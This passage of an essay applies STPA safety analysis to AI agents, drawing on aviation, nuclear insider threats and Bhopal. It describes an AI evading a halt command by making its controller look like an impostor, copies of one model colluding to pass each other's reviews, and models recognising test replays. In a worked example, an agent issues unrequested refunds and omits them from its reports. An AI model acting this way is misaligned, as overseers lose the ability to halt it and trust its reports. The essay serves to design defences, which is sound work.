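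Regulators changed the procedure instead. Three days after the crash, the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) recommended that airlines keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit or take equivalent precautions. A flight attendant could then open the door if a pilot turned dangerous. The BEA thought this would make such an act harder but not impossible. In Morocco in 1994, a captain had deliberately crashed an aircraft with the co-pilot beside him. The rule could also create a new risk by letting another person into the cockpit. An EASA task force knew of no incidents caused by the rule, however.

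The task force saw more room for improvement in pilots' medical care. Between annual examinations, the authorities relied on pilots to report their own illnesses. The co-pilot had developed symptoms in December 2014 and seen several doctors, but he did not tell an aviation medical examiner. The BEA thinks he probably feared losing his licence. He had borrowed about €41,000 for his training and had no insurance against a continuing loss of income. The pilot was the component being controlled, and the authorities relied on him for feedback that he had a reason to withhold.

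The task force recommended evaluating pilots psychologically before they enter service and testing them at random for drugs and alcohol, which does not rely on a pilot volunteering information. It also recommended support programmes where pilots could report problems without punishment, which would give them less reason to hide an illness. An AI company could similarly avoid penalising a model for admitting mistakes, although it is uncertain how much more candid this would make the model.

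An analyst could have found one gap in the feedback without suspecting anybody, by asking what information the air traffic controllers needed. On the flight to Barcelona that morning, the co-pilot had briefly selected 100 feet several times while he was alone. Air traffic control had already cleared the aircraft to descend, so its path looked normal. The aircraft transmitted the selected altitude, but French controllers' screens did not yet display it. More information would not have been enough during the second flight, because nobody outside the cockpit could take over the aircraft.

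An AI agent might exploit a similar safeguard. Barrett and colleagues describe an AI system that avoids a command by manipulating the check on who sent it, making its real controller look like an impostor. Like the door, the check protects against outsiders but can also keep out the people who need to intervene. A company can reduce this danger by having a program outside the agent verify the halt command and stop the agent's machines.

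### Insider threats in nuclear security

Nuclear security staff routinely ask whether an insider could be the threat, a question that the designers of the cockpit door overlooked. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) tells plant operators to consider anyone with authorised access, from senior managers to visiting inspectors, as a potential insider threat. Its *Preventive and protective measures against insider threats* (2020) lists three advantages that insiders may have over outsiders: access, authority and knowledge. Insiders can choose the weakest target and the best moment, and they can steal material over a long period in amounts too small for the measuring equipment to detect.

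One common defence is separation of duties. For example, one employee requests nuclear material, a second releases it and a third checks the stock. Managers do not have to know which employee is dishonest, as long as that employee cannot do all three jobs. An STPA analyst can represent this by requiring commands from two independent controllers before material moves. AI control uses similar reasoning.

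In *I'm Sorry Dave*, Martin and Mercer (2025) argue that companies should apply more of this experience to AI. Martin used to run the British government's centre for protecting national infrastructure, and Mercer researches AI at the Alan Turing Institute. They describe insider risk as a systems problem, in which the insider adapts to the defences and no single process or technology is enough. They also warn that an AI system could accumulate access over time, as employees do, or persuade a manager that it needs more access to do its job.

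These principles fit STPA well, but the safeguards also depend on facts about people. Separation of duties works only if the people sharing the duties are unlikely to collude. The IAEA also expects a non-violent insider who is highly likely to be identified to give up, though such a person may risk the theft itself being noticed.

### Where AI systems differ from human insiders

Separation of duties is much weaker when the workers are copies of one AI model. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, ten of whom are spies. If a spy makes a harmful change and the company picks a colleague at random to review it, the chance that the reviewer is also a spy is 9 in 999, or about 0.9%. If the author and reviewer are copies of one model that works against the company, that chance could be close to 100%. *What's worse, spies or schemers?*, from the AI control organisation Redwood Research, describes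 this as the most important difference between human spies and AI schemers. Martin and Mercer suggest having models from different suppliers check each other. This should help, although models with similar training could still share blind spots.

AI agents also act faster than people and take far more actions, which makes a few harmful ones harder to find. Their controllers may not know what they can do, whereas an employer knows roughly what the limits of human ability are.

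Deterrence is less dependable too. Martin and Mercer note that it is unclear whether an AI system can meaningfully be held accountable. They adapt deterrence to AI by aiming it at outsiders who might plant or manipulate a system, rather than at the system itself.

On the other hand, a company can examine a model in ways it cannot examine an employee. It can read the model's records, control most of the information the model receives, erase its memory and put it in the same situation again. If a model acts harmfully in 2% of such replays, there is a 98% chance of seeing the harmful behavior at least once in 200 independent replays. Redwood Research adds that a company can learn a great deal about a model's other copies by catching one, whereas catching a spy may reveal nothing about other spies. Spies can also meet and plan outside work, where their employer cannot monitor them.

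Like other tests, replays reveal less if the model can recognise them, which it can do without remembering earlier replays. They are most useful for studying behaviour that does not depend on whether the model is being watched, such as the recklessness of Mythos 5.

Redwood Research concludes that companies can extend many defences against spies to AI systems, but that those defences will not be enough. The human precedent shows that STPA can represent a hostile component. It also suggests safeguards to try, though they may not work as well on a model as on a person.

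### Five amendments to the method

Five changes would help analysts apply STPA to a strategic component. Two, recording assumptions along with warning signs and reviewing the system after a change, are already part of published safety practice. The other three are inferences from the evidence on AI systems and human insiders and still need testing.

The simplest inference is that analysts should include the AI component among the possible adversaries in step 4. The *STPA Handbook* already asks whether an adversary could have caused each flaw, and Barrett and colleagues' classification includes deceptive AI systems. Combining these, analysts would ask at every point in the loop whether the component could have caused the problem on purpose. They would not have to believe that it is hostile to ask this.

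Analysts should also ask how a component that knew about each safeguard would respond to it. This step is also an inference, although the IAEA's account of insiders suggests a similar approach. For the cockpit door, the question is "How would a pilot who wanted to crash use this lock?" Analysts repeat the question for each new safeguard until they find one that works even if the component fully understands it.

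A further inference is that the results of adversarial tests should update the controllers' process models. A red team may discover that an agent can get around a restriction, but the people who set the agent's permissions need to hear about it to respond. Analysts can draw the red team as a source of feedback to those people and ask what happens if its report is late, wrong or missing. Carlucci and colleagues already require safeguards to match a model's actual capabilities, and would have the company strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model if it is too capable for them. The amendment adds a way for the company to find out about such a mismatch, but it still depends on tests that bring out the model's full ability.

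*A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (Leveson, 2015) provides the published method for recording assumptions. A leading indicator is a warning sign that appears before an accident. Companies have often looked for general ones, such as a maintenance backlog, with limited success. Leveson derives them from the assumptions behind a particular system's safety, so that each one is a sign that an assumption may no longer hold. Slides from the Flight Safety Foundation (2018) divide the work into four steps: identify the vulnerabilities, identify the existing controls and their assumptions, develop indicators, and plan what to do in response.

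Leveson's example is the 1984 disaster at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, where a tank released a toxic gas. The plant was supposed to keep the chemical cold, but staff had turned off the refrigeration unit, probably to save money. They had also raised the temperature at which the alarm sounded, so they lost the early warning. An audit two years earlier had found many safety devices inoperable or inadequate, but the company did not make sure anyone fixed them. An indicator is therefore useful only if someone has to act on it.

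She selects indicators without using probabilities, partly because past estimates have been poor. Boeing assumed that a battery problem on its 787 would occur once in ten million flight hours, but it occurred twice in the first 52,000. Avoiding probabilities also suits a strategic component, whose choices do not have a fixed failure rate.

The payment company could use the method as follows. The entries in the table are inferences, not examples from Leveson.

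| Assumption | Sign that it may be failing | Planned response |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot alter the bank's records | The agent gains access to the program that imports them | Remove the access and compare past imports with the bank's own copy |
| The agent cannot predict which changes the team will inspect | A later audit finds more unsafe changes in uninspected work than in inspected work | Change how the team selects its sample and hold back new changes |
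| Tests have shown the agent's full ability | The agent does something in real use that it failed to do in a test | Restrict the agent and repeat the tests |

The agent must not be able to influence these indicators. If it writes the audit report or sets the alarm threshold, it can influence the indicator just as it can influence the feedback the indicator is meant to check. Like a clean audit, an indicator that shows no problem is also weaker evidence about a strategic component than about a non-strategic one.

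The last amendment is to repeat the analysis when the company replaces the model, partly because the monitors may still be calibrated to the old one. Barrett and colleagues recommend regular audits and procedures for managing change. Martin and Mercer add that an upgrade may receive less scrutiny than the original system.

Applying this to the whole hazard analysis is a small further inference. The losses and hazards would probably stay the same, so analysts could focus on the loss scenarios and the recorded assumptions. Until they finish, the new model should not inherit permissions that the company granted based on its predecessor's record.

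### The missing halt command, worked through

In the payment example, one unsafe control action is that the safety team does not halt the agent while it issues refunds outside its task. The reports look normal, so this is one of the scenarios in which unsafe feedback leads to the wrong decision.

Thomas has analysts look for broad solutions, such as adding a source of feedback, changing who is responsible for a decision or adding another controller, before they fill in the details of a scenario. This order is especially useful here because a good broad solution can prevent many scenarios that nobody has thought of. For the payment agent, the obvious broad solution is feedback that doesn't come from the agent. The analysts then work out the details separately for an agent that makes mistakes and for a strategic one.

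| | Ordinary scenario | Strategic scenario |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent does | It changes a shared setting and does not realise that this triggers extra refunds | It issues refunds that nobody requested, expecting the team to rely on its summary |
| Why the report looks normal | The summary covers only the files named in the task | The agent leaves the refunds out of the summary |
| What the team believes | The agent is keeping to its task | The agent is keeping to its task |
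| Requirement | The report must include the effects of each change, taken from the payment system's own log | The team must get transfer records directly from the bank, and the agent must have no way to alter them |

The first requirement would also catch the strategic agent if the agent could not alter the payment system's log, but the analysts cannot assume this because the agent maintains that system. They discover that they need a source outside the agent's reach only when they work through the second scenario.

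Next they ask how the agent would respond if it knew about the bank's records. It might make improper refunds look like genuine ones, or do its damage before anyone compares the records. The company can limit the damage in either case with a cap on refunds that the bank enforces. If the cap is $5,000 a day, the agent cannot refund more than that in a day, whatever its reasons and whether or not anyone notices. But the loss could still reach $150,000 over 30 days, so the company also needs the independent records to discover it.

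A company should also plan what to do if it discovers that the reports were wrong. Carlucci and colleagues propose that it identify the decisions people made using unreliable feedback and review them against the original data. At the payment company, these would include the decision not to halt the agent and any decision to give it more access because its reports looked good.

### Strategies nobody has listed and work nobody can judge

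The amendments do not give analysts a complete list of a component's possible strategies, because asking how the agent would respond to a safeguard produces only the responses that somebody can think of. Leveson describes a bias that makes this worse, in which people who cannot imagine how an event could happen tend to conclude that it is impossible or very unlikely. The more capable a component is compared with the analysts, the less they can conclude from failing to imagine a strategy. Limits such as the refund cap reduce this problem, but a company can set them only on routes to harm that it knows about and can block without making the agent useless.

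The amendments also cannot enable controllers to evaluate work they do not understand, a problem Wentworth raised about AI safety research. Chief executives can learn something from sales, customers and courts about work they cannot judge directly. If an AI system designs the safeguards for its successor, controllers may have no comparable results to check until people are already relying on the design.

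Barrett and colleagues argue that trying to draw a control structure could be useful even if a very advanced AI system is impossible to control, because the attempt could help designers realise that they cannot control the system and should not build it. They are responding to the objection that there may be little point in drawing a control structure if no effective one exists.

This is a good reason to do the analysis, but STPA cannot settle the question alone. Analysts may miss an adequate control structure that exists, or draw a convincing one that does not work. Barrett and colleagues also say that their framework is not intended to decide whether companies should train more capable systems. Their reply would affect practice only if developers accepted that they need evidence of adequate control before they build, and so treated a failure to find it as a reason against the project.

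Someone would also need the authority to stop the project. Analysts could include this decision in the control structure by treating approval to build a system as a control action. One can infer from the handbook's rules that this approval would be unsafe when nobody can tell whether the system's safeguards work. Analysts could then look, before the system exists, for causes of unsafe approval, such as commercial pressure or a reviewer whom executives can overrule.
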